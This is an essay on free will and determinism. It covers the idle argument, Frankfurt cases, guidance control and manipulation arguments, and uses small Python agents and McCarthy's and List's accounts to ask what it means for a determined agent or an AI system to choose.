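Cicero points out that the argument doesn't need the word "fated". We could just as well say that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, but he denied that this makes our actions pointless. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. It is a simple fact that Socrates will die on a certain day, because the day is fixed whatever he does. It is a complex fact that Laius will have a son, Oedipus, because he can't have this son without sleeping with a woman. Similarly, if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he must have an opponent. Chrysippus called such facts co-fated ("condestinate" in Rackham's translation).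 A sick person's call to the doctor may likewise be fated along with the recovery.

The sentence "You will recover whether or not you call a doctor" is ambiguous. If you are going to recover, then you will either call a doctor and recover or not call one and recover. But this gives you no reason to skip the call. You would have a reason only if you would recover even without calling, and fate alone doesn't guarantee that.

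Chrysippus's reply is incomplete, because two events can both be fated without one depending on the other. For example, you might be fated to call a doctor and to recover, even though the doctor is useless and you would have recovered anyway. We know by logic alone that Milo can't wrestle without an opponent, but we need to know something about medicine to tell whether your recovery depends on calling the doctor.

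Critics of compatibilism can reject the idle argument too. One of them, the biologist Jerry Coyne, says in *Misunderstandings about determinism* (2015), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, that the most common misconception he meets is that determinism makes it useless to try to influence anyone. He replies that a friendly dog will soon start to avoid you if you kick it every time you see it.

Cicero reports a better argument against Chrysippus from the philosopher Carneades, who thought the idle argument was poorly worked out. Carneades argued that if everything has antecedent causes, then all events are closely connected, everything happens by necessity, and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Carneades doesn't assume that our choices make no difference, so correcting the causal graph doesn't answer him. His argument is closer to the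 consequence argument and needs the same kind of reply.

### Two agents in the same world

In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Gary Drescher imagines a deterministic virtual world in which an agent stands between some fruit and a cliff. The program fixes everything that happens there from the start, but an agent that works out what would follow from each move and makes the best one will still get the fruit. Drescher rejects the objection that no choice really takes place because the outcome was already determined. He replies that one might as well say a computer never really adds up a list of numbers because the total was already determined.

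Here is a small version of such a world, with a second agent that has accepted the idle argument:

```
def chooser():
    value = {"left": -100, "stay": 0, "right": 10}
    return max(value, key=value.get)

def idler():
    return "stay"

def world(agent):
    result = {"left": "falls", "stay": "goes hungry", "right": "eats"}
    return result[agent()]
```

`world(chooser)` always returns "eats", and `world(idler)` always returns "goes hungry". Since nothing differs between the two runs except the agent, the result depends on the agent. We can also write a world in which the idle argument would be sound:

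```
def fated_world(agent):
    agent()
    return "eats"
```

Here both agents eat. The two worlds are equally deterministic, and we couldn't tell them apart by watching only `chooser`, because it moves right and then eats in both. We see the difference only when we put in `idler`.

The comparison gives a programmer a good reason to install `chooser`. But `idler` is a different program, so we still don't know what would have happened if `chooser` itself had stayed put.

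We could instead leave `chooser` where it is, wait for it to return "right", and then overwrite its move with "stay" before the result is looked up. The agent then goes hungry. Yudkowsky calls this counterfactual surgery, which means altering one event and tracing its effects forward. It gives a definite answer but describes a world in which the agent's move isn't the one its code returned. The surgery is also straightforward here only because `world` runs the agent once. If `world` contained a predictor that also ran `chooser`, we would have to decide whether to overwrite the prediction too.

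### Whether anything is avoidable

Dennett makes the bolder claim that determinism doesn't make everything inevitable. *Determinism and Inevitability* (Steward, 2006) sets out his argument from *Freedom Evolves* (2003). Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. Each cell has eight neighbors. If exactly three of them are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. Otherwise, it will be off. This rule fixes everything that happens on the grid. Yet some patterns glide across it, others destroy gliders that run into them and then repair themselves, and enthusiasts design patterns that can survive collisions.

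Dennett argues that some deterministic worlds contain things that avoid harm. Whatever they avoid is avoidable, and "inevitable" means unavoidable, so not everything in those worlds is inevitable.

Steward objects that the harms in question don't happen. When incompatibilists say that everything is inevitable in a deterministic world, they mean everything that happens there. They can agree that the baseball's hitting you was not inevitable, since it missed, and still hold that your ducking was inevitable.

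To answer them, Dennett needs to say that the ball could have hit you. He and Taylor hold that a claim about what could have happened is about some set of possible worlds, and that we shouldn't include only worlds exactly like ours up to that moment. If we include worlds that differ slightly, perhaps because you blinked, the ball hits you in some of them.

Steward replies that "inevitable" must then be ambiguous in the same way. Your ducking was not inevitable if we allow for slightly different conditions, but it was inevitable given the conditions exactly as they were. People who worry about determinism usually want to know what they could have done in the situation they were actually in, and she thinks Dennett owes them an explanation of why they needn't worry about that. (She has doubts about explaining "could have" through possible worlds at all.)

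I think Steward is right about the argument.

Ducking a baseball still matters to the person who ducks, because the ball would otherwise have hit them. But the miss is evidence that the outcome depended on the person, not that they could have stood still in exactly those circumstances.

### Whether the argument needs a block universe

Yudkowsky presents his view in terms of a block universe, the eternalist picture in which time is a fourth dimension. A reader commented under *Timeless Control* that we don't ordinarily think about time this way. On the ordinary view, the future doesn't exist yet, and changing it means changing what is likely to happen.

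The argument about the lamp still holds despite this objection. If 7:02 doesn't exist at 7:00, there is nothing there to change, and when 7:02 arrives the lamp is in only one state. The probability of an outcome can change. At 7:00 the lamp might have an even chance of being on at 7:02, and once someone has flipped the switch it is almost certain to be on then. But this is a change in a probability between 7:00 and 7:01, much like the change in the rock's future-in-isolation.

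Someone who believes the future is open can make a stronger claim. Cicero reports that the Epicureans held some statements about the future to be neither true nor false. On that view, flipping the switch might make "The lamp will be on at 7:02" true when it was previously neither true nor false. This would settle an open question without turning an "off" into an "on", so the regress doesn't start. If control means settling what nothing has yet settled, determinism rules it out. A compatibilist has to say that you can settle whether the lamp will be on even though the distant past also settles it, because the past does so only through you. The lamp example doesn't show that the compatibilist is right about this.

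Another of Yudkowsky's examples depends more heavily on the block universe. Suppose that at 6:30 you rescue three toddlers from a burning orphanage, and that you had whatever kind of free will you like. At 7:30 nobody can alter the rescue, but you still deserve credit for it. Yudkowsky asks why a fixed future should threaten freedom any more than a fixed past does, given that "past" and "future" are only perspectives from somewhere within the block. An incompatibilist can answer that the rescue is fixed at 7:30 because you carried it out, whereas under determinism it was fixed before you were born. The example shows that a choice can be free even though nobody can alter it afterward, which incompatibilists already accept.

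In *Evolution Beyond Determinism*, Brincker (2015) makes a related criticism of Dennett. She accepts that his kind of free will may be compatible with determinism, but thinks his timeless picture of reality fits badly with his own account of how self-control gradually evolved. She prefers a theory that treats time and interaction as basic. Someone who adopted such a theory could still accept what Yudkowsky says about the lamp.

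### Rocks determine things too

If controlling an outcome only means determining it, then even a rock can have control. A rock that rolls into a fence determines which post breaks. The causal chain runs through the rock just as it runs through a person. The rock also passes the test we gave the two agents. If a round stone and a flat one are placed at the top of the same slope, the round one will roll down and break the fence, while the flat one will stay where it is.

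Chrysippus himself compared assent to the rolling of a roller. Someone who pushes a roller starts it moving but doesn't give it its capacity to roll. In the same way, he said, what we see prompts us to assent to something, but the assent comes from our own nature. This may explain why the assent is ours, but by the same reasoning the rolling would be the roller's own. Dennett denies that causing something is enough to control it, and *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019) illustrates the difference with remote control and ballistic trajectories.

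So Yudkowsky's argument removes an obstacle to saying that determined agents have control, but controlling an outcome takes more than settling it. `idler` settles that it will go hungry just as surely as `chooser` settles that it will eat, although `idler` compares nothing. Control must also involve something that separates agents from rocks, such as the way an agent compares its options or corrects its course.

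## What makes a determined process a controller

A rolling rock and a thermostat both determine what happens next, but only the thermostat corrects for disturbances. It runs the furnace for longer if someone opens a window, whereas a log laid across the slope stops the rock. Dennett (2018), in *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, describes a "simple autonomy" that bacteria, oak trees and ants have. It requires only sensitivity, by which he means a capacity to track the opportunities that matter to the organism, so an organism can have it without being conscious.

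Many philosophers have thought that control requires more than one course of action to be open at the moment of acting. If they are right, and if determinism leaves only one course open, then no determined process controls anything, however sensitive it is.

### The idle intervener

Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) attacked the principle that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. If the principle is false, the control that responsibility requires doesn't depend on having alternatives.

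Frankfurt began with examples involving threats. Jones has already decided to do something for his own reasons when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have moved any reasonable person, but Jones acts on his original decision. He seems fully responsible, although he would have given in to the threat if he hadn't already decided. An objector can say that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example.

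In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If it becomes clear that Jones will decide on something else, Black will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain to make him decide on and perform the action Black wants. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black.

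Frankfurt explains that Black's readiness to intervene made any other action impossible but did not help produce the one Jones performed. Without Black, everything would have happened in the same way and for the same reasons. A machine or a natural force could also play Black's part.

We can put Black in charge of `chooser` and `idler`, the two agents that stood between the cliff and the fruit. `chooser` compared the three moves and went right, while `idler` always stayed where it was.

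```
def black(agent):
    forecast = agent()
    if forecast != "right":
        return "right"      # Black steps in
    return agent()          # Black stays out of it
```

Both `black(chooser)` and `black(idler)` return "right", and so would a call with any other agent. But `chooser` goes right because of its own comparison, and `idler` goes right because of Black. (Frankfurt's Black would change the decision as well as the move, but this simpler version is enough to show the difference.)

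Under Frankfurt's replacement principle, a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Without the word "only", an incompatibilist could say that a determined person always acts because he could not do otherwise, and is therefore never responsible. Frankfurt replied that such a person may also be acting as he does because he really wants to.

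### The twitch

Black has to know what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides on one option and never before he decides on the other. Robert Kane and David Widerker built a dilemma from this sign. If the twitch, or whatever causes it, determines the decision, an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that Jones is responsible, and the example assumes what is in dispute. If nothing determines the decision, Jones can still decide the other way after twitching, so he has an alternative.

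According to Cain (2014), this objection seems to be generally accepted as the most pressing difficulty for examples that rely on a prior sign. In *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples*, he argues that Kane's version overlooks an ambiguity. A decision might be undetermined at each earlier moment even though all the earlier moments together determine it. For example, the chance that Jones will change his mind might keep shrinking as the decision approaches and reach zero only when he decides. Cain holds that Kane has not ruled out a successful example with such a decision.

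Alfred Mele and David Robb tried to escape the dilemma in *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) with a new example. In it, a hidden process in a man's brain will produce a certain decision at a set time unless he reaches the same decision on his own at that moment, so nobody has to watch for a sign. Widerker and Derk Pereboom later designed their own examples, but Lockie (2014) argues in *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases* that these still fail to overturn the principle.

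A constant program is on the deterministic side of the dilemma. Black's test run is a perfect sign, because `chooser` returns the same move every time. Someone who already thinks that `chooser` has no control over its move won't change their mind on seeing `black(chooser)`, but they should agree that its lack of control isn't due to Black. John Martin Fischer similarly concluded in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that an incompatibilist can accept Frankfurt's point about alternatives and still believe that determinism rules out responsibility for some other reason.

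Kadri Vihvelin, a compatibilist, argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt's strategy for defending compatibilism is a bad one. She and others who explain abilities as dispositions say that Jones could have done otherwise, because Black's presence doesn't change Jones's own capacities, much as packing foam doesn't make a glass less fragile.

### Guidance control

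Fischer distinguishes *regulative control*, the power both to bring something about and to refrain from bringing it about, from *guidance control*, which depends on how the action actually comes about. Jones has only guidance control over his action.

Compatibilists who rely on guidance control needn't refute the consequence argument. Cyr and Gilley (2025) point out in *No Easy Compatibilism* that these compatibilists can accept the argument as sound and still hold that people are morally responsible and have whatever freedom responsibility requires. Other compatibilists, such as Christian List, also try to preserve alternative possibilities.

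The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains guidance control with a story about Frank Zappa playing the banjo. Zappa would switch to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked him to, except that Jerry Garcia, in the role of Black, is ready to make him keep playing the banjo. Fischer therefore tests the process that actually produces Zappa's playing, which he calls the mechanism, rather than Zappa as a whole. He asks what the mechanism would do if Garcia were out of the way. It would respond to Hendrix's request, so Zappa has guidance control.

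In 1998 Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a standard for the mechanism, which they called moderate reasons-responsiveness. The mechanism doesn't have to respond to every good reason, because then nobody who knowingly did wrong would have guidance control. But it has to respond to more than a single reason, because someone with a bizarre pattern of responses could do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz and wouldn't stop for $100 but would for $1,000. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, she would fail the test because her responses would make no sense.

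Fischer and Ravizza also separate receptivity, the capacity to recognize reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to act on them. Matilda might hear that her mother is badly hurt and admit that she ought to help, but keep waltzing. Her mechanism is receptive to this reason but doesn't react to it. She can still have guidance control because Fischer and Ravizza require a rich and coherent pattern of receptivity, but hold that reacting to one reason is enough to show a general capacity to react.

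If determinism is true, Matilda would ignore the news about her mother every time the same circumstances came up. On this account, the evidence that she could respond to reasons therefore has to come from other reasons, such as the $1,000. Critics have objected to this because we would blame her for ignoring the news about her mother.

### A thermostat, a chess program and a fixed move

The thermostat's responses are coherent but very narrow. If you hold a candle under its sensor in a freezing room, it will switch the furnace off, and no other fact about the room will change this response. It has control in the minimal sense that Dennett's bacteria do, but it falls well short of moderate reasons-responsiveness.

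A chess program comes much closer. If we move an enemy bishop so that it attacks the program's queen, the search will usually find a different move, and similar threats will change its play in similar ways. It even has something like the distinction between receptivity and reactivity, since a bug might let the search detect a threat but keep the result from affecting the move. But all the reasons it responds to are about chess, so it won't lose on purpose to cheer up a child. Fischer and Ravizza require a response to some moral reasons, so the program doesn't meet their condition for moral responsibility. If we only want to know whether it controls its moves, though, chess reasons seem to be the ones that matter.

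A program that prints "e4" whatever the position has no guidance control over what it prints. In the opening position, the chess program might print "e4" too, and it is a good move there. We can tell the two programs apart only by trying other positions, in many of which "e4" is a blunder or illegal.

If we write the opening position into the chess program's code, it becomes a constant program, but we can still use Fischer's method to distinguish it from the fixed-move program. Fischer removed Garcia to see what Zappa's mechanism would do. Likewise, we can keep the search procedure and replace the position. We can also keep the comparison in `agent()` and change the values of the two bills. This requires editing the code, but the part we are testing stays the same.

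The method works only if we can say which part is the mechanism, and critics complain that Fischer and Ravizza give no principled way to do so. In one of their examples, Brown is addicted to a drug called Plezu and resists it only when a very strong reason gives him extra energy or focus. Fischer and Ravizza say a different mechanism is then at work. Critics ask why it isn't the same mechanism, one that responds only to strong reasons. Ishtiyaque Haji's related theory is more specific and holds fixed the desire that leads to the action, together with the agent's scheme of values.

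In `agent()` it is natural to treat the comparison as the mechanism and the two numbers as the reasons. But someone could instead define the mechanism as "compare 10 with 5", which leaves nothing to vary. If an optimizing compiler removes the comparison, the compiled program has no more guidance control than the fixed-move program, even though its output is unchanged.

### Whose mechanism it is

Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the agent's own. On their view, a person comes to own it by taking responsibility for it. She has to see that what she does affects the world and accept that other people may fairly hold her to moral expectations. She also has to reach these beliefs in an appropriate way, not through brainwashing or trickery.

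Having a view of itself seems a lot to require of a mere controller. The thermostat, the chess program and the fixed-move program all fail that requirement. Haji treats a responsive mechanism as enough for control, and separately requires, for moral responsibility, that the agent's values be authentically hers. On his account, the chess program can control its moves whether or not its standards are its own.

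Ownership is meant to deal with cases like Mele's story of Sweet Sally. She is one of the kindest people on earth until a team of psychologists replaces her values with a killer's while she sleeps. In De Marco and Cyr's retelling in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, she wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbor, reflects on it, sees no good reason not to, and carries out a careful plan. Her reasoning works, but many people judge that she isn't responsible. Mele suggests that agents aren't autonomous if they have values they can't shed and acquired those values in a way that bypassed their capacity to evaluate them.

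If an intruder changes a chess program's table of piece values so that it will give up its queen for a pawn, the search still responds to every threat as the new table directs. The program still steers the game, but toward positions that the intruder prefers. The program never had a capacity to evaluate its table, so "its own values" can mean little more than the values it came with. Mele's condition hardly applies, because there was no such capacity for the intruder to bypass.

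### Agents built for one result

An agent might also come with values that somebody selected in order to get a particular action. In Mele's zygote argument, a goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and its complete state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She therefore assembles a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will deliberate, act on his own judgment and thereby bring the event about. The argument has two premises:

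1. Ernie is neither free nor responsible when he performs this action.
2. Ernie doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.

It follows that ordinary people in such a universe are not free or responsible either.

Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion through four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills White after reasoning in a way that satisfies the usual compatibilist conditions.

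- Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes his reasoning egoistic enough to produce the decision to kill.
- They program him at the beginning of his life to reason this way.
- He grows up in a community that instills the same egoism in him.
- He becomes the same sort of man in an ordinary deterministic world, with no manipulators.

Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in any of them, and that the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

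A programmer can do what Diana did without knowing the state of the universe. Suppose the programmer wants a machine to go right. She takes `chooser`, adjusts its three values until it returns "right", and installs it. The comparison is as responsive as before, but she picked the values to get this result.

In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd argues that Diana's lack of worry that Ernie will use his free will in some way she doesn't like indicates that he isn't free to do otherwise. The programmer has nothing to worry about either. But a stranger who found the code and ran it once would be just as confident without having designed anything, so the confidence seems to come from knowing the output. In any case, Todd is arguing against the claim that determined agents can do otherwise, and someone who relies on guidance control can grant his conclusion.

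### Accepting the designed agent

Some compatibilists think Ernie is free. Frankfurt went furthest, holding that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is responsible for acting on it. He argued that circumstances we don't control shape all of us, and that it doesn't matter whether they are natural forces or somebody's plans. For a similar reason, Fischer holds Ernie responsible. In *Zygote Argument Remixed* he imagines an ordinary couple who conceive Ernie with specific intentions about what he will do thirty years later. Their intentions seem irrelevant to whether the grown man is responsible.

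Michael McKenna runs Pereboom's argument backward, starting from the ordinary deterministic world. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to say that Plum isn't responsible there, and so should be undecided. If neighboring cases don't differ in any relevant way, the same person should also be undecided about the button case. This doesn't show that Plum is free, but it takes away Pereboom's starting point, that Plum isn't responsible in that case.

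The designed agent is easier to accept as a controller when the question is only about control. Two copies of `chooser`, one written to produce "right" and the other given the same numbers by chance, go through the same steps. If the accidental copy controls its move, it is hard to see how the programmer's purpose could stop the designed copy from controlling its own.

### Looking for a difference

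Other compatibilists accept that some manipulated agents are not free but say that ordinary determined agents differ from them. They may say that an ordinary agent's capacities were not bypassed, or that nobody manipulated the agent. In *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, De Marco discusses deciding between these accounts by imagining that a natural force makes the same change. If a freak electromagnetic storm had altered Sally's values, her capacities would still have been bypassed, but nobody would have manipulated her. De Marco defends the bypassing account. However, that account can't distinguish Ernie from ordinary determined agents, because he had no capacities to bypass when Diana acted.

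Stephen Kearns offers a dilemma in *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012). If Diana's manipulation is what makes Ernie unfree, he differs from ordinary determined people, whom nobody manipulated. If it isn't, Ernie should seem just as unfree when the story is told without her, but Kearns thinks stories of determined people without manipulators don't produce the same intuition.

Andrei Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) replies only to the case with the button. It argues that when neuroscientists intervene directly, Plum doesn't act intentionally at all, because his mental states no longer lead to the action in the right way. Similarly, a man who wants to spill his drink as a signal doesn't spill it intentionally if the thought makes his hand shake so much that he spills it by accident. Ordinary determinism doesn't disrupt the link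 between mental states and action in this way. If Buckareff is right, Pereboom loses his most persuasive case, but the cases of Ernie and the Plum who was programmed at birth are unaffected.

Programmers can also differ in a way we can't see by watching the program run. If the fruit turned out to be poisonous, a programmer who wanted `chooser` to do well would lower the value of going right, and `chooser` would stay put. A programmer who wanted it to go right would leave the value high, so the move would depend on her aim and not on what is good for the agent. This gives her a kind of control over the move that the other programmer doesn't have, although `chooser` does the same comparison for both.

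The programmer's control needn't exclude the program's. Dennett contrasts remote control with ballistic trajectories. Someone flying a drone can keep correcting its course, but someone who throws a ball can't correct it after letting go. The neuroscientists with the button are more like the pilot, whereas Diana only creates Ernie, and he makes any corrections over the next thirty years. Incompatibilists aren't satisfied, because she foresaw those corrections.

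Making the agent's choice partly random wouldn't satisfy them either. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, who undergoes the same treatment as Sally in a world that isn't deterministic. Until the last moment, she might kill one neighbor, kill his twin or pass out. If she still seems not to be responsible, determinism can't be the whole problem. Mickelson suggests that luck in how Ernie was made, rather than deterministic laws, undermines his freedom, because he didn't create himself in the way that free will would require. On that view, free will is impossible for everyone, whether or not determinism is true. But self-creation is a far stronger requirement than responsiveness, and a chess program can respond to a threatened queen without having written its own code.

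## What "could have chosen otherwise" means inside a decision procedure

Before a chess program plays a move, it works out what would follow from many moves it won't play. Someone watching the search might say the program could take the bishop, meaning only that this is one of the moves it is comparing. Yudkowsky argues in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) that people mean much the same when they say they could have done something else.

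### Reachable states

Yudkowsky starts from some of the earliest AI programs, which were simple planners. A programmer gives the planner a starting state, a goal and a set of actions that each turn one state into another. In forward chaining, the planner builds up a collection of states that it has found a way to reach from the start. When the goal enters the collection, the planner has a plan. Any state that can be reached from a reachable state is also reachable, just as someone who can drive from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley can drive from San Jose to Berkeley.

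Suppose that `chooser`, the agent between the cliff and the fruit, now has to plan two moves ahead:

```
start --left---> cliff edge --jump---> bottom of the cliff  (-100)
                            --wait---> cliff edge           (0)
start --right--> fruit tree --climb--> fruit                (10)
                            --wait---> fruit tree           (0)
```

At first the collection contains only the starting point. The first step adds the cliff edge and the fruit tree, and the second adds the bottom of the cliff and the fruit. The planner then compares the values and outputs "right" and "climb". If no sequence of moves leads to a bird's nest across the canyon, the nest never enters the collection. The agent won't end up at the nest or at the bottom of the cliff, but of the two, only the bottom of the cliff is reachable.

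The bottom of the cliff counts as reachable because jumping leads there. But the planner can't show that jumping is reachable in the same way, because it has no earlier step to start from. Yudkowsky says a planner has to count its own actions as reachable from the start, because otherwise it would have nothing to search.

A planner can also rule out states without trying to reach them. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, we have to cover a board of 24 squares with 12 dominoes. If we color the squares alternately grey and yellow, each domino covers one square of each color, so a board with unequal numbers of the two colors can't be covered. Anyone who sees this will stop trying. Yudkowsky thinks that when people hear that the world is deterministic, they likewise rule out all of their actions except one. But a planner can't start by ruling out every action except the one it will take, because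 it has to search to find out which action that is.

He concludes that a decision algorithm can't produce an output without working out the consequences of many outputs, only one of which it will give. This is slightly too strong, because a planner that tried "right, climb" first and stopped at the first good plan would never evaluate the jump. But it would still have to work out where a plan leads before choosing it. The one-line program that returns "take the ten" skips this step only because whoever wrote it had already made the comparison.

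### How both statements about the cliff can be true

Yudkowsky reads "I could jump off the cliff" with an unspoken "if I wanted to". On this reading, the sentence is true of our agent, because the moves "left" and "jump" would take it to the bottom. It is also impossible that the agent will jump, because its procedure, with these values, never outputs those moves. The two statements don't conflict, because the first is about where the moves lead and the second is about which moves the procedure selects.

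They seem to conflict partly because "could" can also mean that something has at least a small probability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" doesn't mean that I could have one whenever I wanted to. An agent that is still deciding usually gives some probability to each action it is considering, so the two senses are easy to confuse.

Yudkowsky's account resembles the conditional analysis of ability because of its unspoken "if I wanted to", and it has the same trouble with the man who can't bring himself to choose a red candy. It implies that he could take the candy, as long as his planning still includes that among the possible actions. An incompatibilist will say that this sense of "could" is too weak for free will.

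Yudkowsky concludes that possibility is in the mind. He compares it to the probability that an unseen coin landed heads, which is a fact about our uncertainty and not about the coin. He also asks which arrangement of quarks would make it true that there *could* be four apples on a table that has three.

But people can be wrong about what is reachable. A man in a locked room who believes the door is unlocked will count the corridor as reachable. He is wrong because of the door, so whether he could reach the corridor depends on something outside his mind.

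### "I can, but I won't"

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had already proposed a definition of "can" that depends on the agent's surroundings. His paper *Free Will – Even for Robots* (McCarthy, 2000) opens with "I can, but I won't", which he credits to Sarah McCarthy at age four. He wanted to design robots that could represent this thought and act on it.

McCarthy treats the world as a set of simple machines that send signals to one another. To find out what one machine can do, we disconnect its output wires and consider every sequence of signals we could send along them instead. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence would produce it, even if the machine would never send that sequence.

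His example has three deterministic machines, the second of which is a counter that starts at 0. At each tick, the counter adds the number that machine 1 sends plus twice the number that machine 3 sends. Machine 1 sends 2 at the first tick and 1 at every later tick, while machine 3 always sends 0. The counter therefore reads 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and never shows 1.

- Machine 1 can make the counter show 1, but won't. If it sent 1 at the first tick, the counter would go from 0 to 1.
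- Machine 3 can't make the counter show 1. Machine 1 has already added 2 at the first tick, and the counter never goes down.

What a person can do depends on where we make the break. If we make it at the joints, a person can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would carry him over. If we make it at the nerves that lead to the muscles, he can't jump over it, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. McCarthy also imagines an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain. If we make the break there, the person can't dial the President's private number, because he doesn't know it.

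If we kept narrowing "can" in this way, we would reach a notion on which a person can do only what he actually does. McCarthy calls that notion superfluous and thinks we shouldn't look for a single best one. An incompatibilist will reply that, under determinism, the narrowest notion is the one that matters for freedom, because it holds everything about the person fixed.

On McCarthy's definition, what a machine can do depends on its place in the world and not on what is inside it. The one-line program can therefore output "take the five" in the same sense as `agent()` can. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, adds a requirement about the inside. An agent has simple deterministic free will if one part of it computes the available actions and their consequences, and another part selects the action with the consequences it prefers. He writes this in the situation calculus, a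 logical language for reasoning about actions, in which Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if action a happens in situation s:

```
Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) =
    if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s))
    then a1 else a2
```

McCarthy applies the formulas to a man he calls greedy John. Action A1 would leave John with $2 million, A2 would leave him with $1 million, and John always prefers having more money. The facts about Result specify the outcome of each action but don't determine which one John will do, so by themselves they are a nondeterministic theory. Once we add the rule for Choose, it follows that John does A1. The nondeterministic theory is part of the deterministic one, and John needs it to make his choice.

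Two programs can behave identically although only one has this kind of free will. An ordinary tic-tac-toe program compares moves, while another could play the same moves by looking up each position in a table. McCarthy says the second would not have free will in his sense. He also excludes reflexes, such as an animal blinking when something flies at its eye, but he counts an animal as exercising free will when it weighs the risk of walking through thorny bushes.

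McCarthy suggests a way to test whether an ape can predict where its choices lead. The ape moves a lever left or right to push a treat off a shelf. The treat then bounces off six baffles, each set in one of two positions, and ends up with the ape or with a rival. There are 64 possible settings. If the ape practiced on 32 of them and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it could make these predictions.

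### Alternatives at the level of agents

The philosopher Christian List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, accepts that free will requires the agent to have more than one possible course of action, with no "if she wanted to" attached. He argues that she can have this even if physics is deterministic, because what is possible for an agent depends on her state as a psychological theory describes it. That description leaves out most of the physical detail, so many physical states can realize the same agent-level state.

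Here is a small model of the kind List has in mind. Ann is in the kitchen at 8:00, and there are four possible physical states of the world:

| Physical state at 8:00 | Agent-level state at 8:00 | Physical state at 8:01 | Agent-level state at 8:01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | Ann is deciding what to drink | q1 | Ann makes tea |
| p2 | Ann is deciding what to drink | q2 | Ann makes tea |
| p3 | Ann is deciding what to drink | q3 | Ann makes coffee |
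| p4 | Ann is asleep | q4 | Ann is asleep |

Each physical state at 8:00 leads to exactly one state at 8:01, so the physics is deterministic. But the agent-level state "Ann is deciding what to drink" leads to tea in some rows and coffee in others. List counts something as possible at a given time if it happens in some possible history that matches the actual one up to that time. Suppose the actual state is p1. Only the first row matches it physically, so coffee is physically impossible. The first three rows all match it at the agent level, so coffee is possible for Ann.

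List takes the agent-level description seriously because the best theories of human behavior use it. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* compares someone who looks for free will in physics to someone who denies that unemployment exists because quantum mechanics doesn't mention it. *Decision theory presupposes free will* (List, 2024) argues that decision theory makes sense as an account of choice only if agents really choose between alternatives.

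### Whether this is only ignorance of detail

A natural objection is that coffee seems possible only because the description leaves out whether the state is p1 or p3. Anyone who knew it was p1 would know that Ann would make tea. List anticipates the charge that he defines free will into existence by relying on the limited knowledge of the special sciences, such as psychology and economics. He replies that beliefs and desires also appear only in higher-level descriptions, and few people doubt that they are real.

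The charge is wrong if it means that List's possibilities depend on what somebody knows. An observer who knew that the state was p1 could still agree with everything in the table, including that the same agent-level state sometimes leads to coffee. But the same is true of a tossed coin. If we describe the toss without its exact speed and spin, some physical states that fit the description lead to heads and others to tails. List says his model can show how chance arises in a deterministic world. So the branching may be objective, but it doesn't by itself give Ann more control than the coin has.

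Cyr and Gilley object that List has changed which facts he holds fixed. If we hold fixed the laws and all the physical facts about the past, only one future is possible for Ann, because her agent-level state depends on the physical one. For her to make coffee, the world would have had to be in p3 at 8:00. List therefore has to give up the fixity of the past or of the laws, as traditional compatibilists do, and Cyr and Gilley say he gives no reason to think that doing so is less of a problem for his view. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, goes further with a probabilistic model meant to show that, on List's own assumptions, physical determinism makes it impossible to do otherwise at the agent level too.

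List also considers the worry that if Ann's state leaves both drinks open, she chooses tea only by chance. He answers that an option can be possible without being rational. Martin Luther, for example, could have renounced his criticism of the Church, but only reaffirming it fitted his convictions.

This answer may work for people, who sometimes act against their own judgment, but it doesn't work for `chooser`. Its agent-level state presumably includes the values it gives to the three moves. Every physical state in which a machine holds those values and runs the code correctly leads to "right", so the future doesn't branch at the agent level. We could make it branch by leaving the values out of the description, but then the description would omit what the agent wants. List accepts that determinism at the psychological level would undermine free will in his sense, so on his account `chooser`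 seems to have no alternatives. On McCarthy's account it has three, because he asks where each move would lead and doesn't require that the agent's state leave the choice open.

### AI systems as choosers

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies his view to machines. He first posted the paper in December 2024 and posted the final version in August 2025. He gives three conditions for free will:

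- The system is an intentional agent, which means that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative possibilities to choose from.
- It has causal control, in the sense that those states make the difference to what it does.

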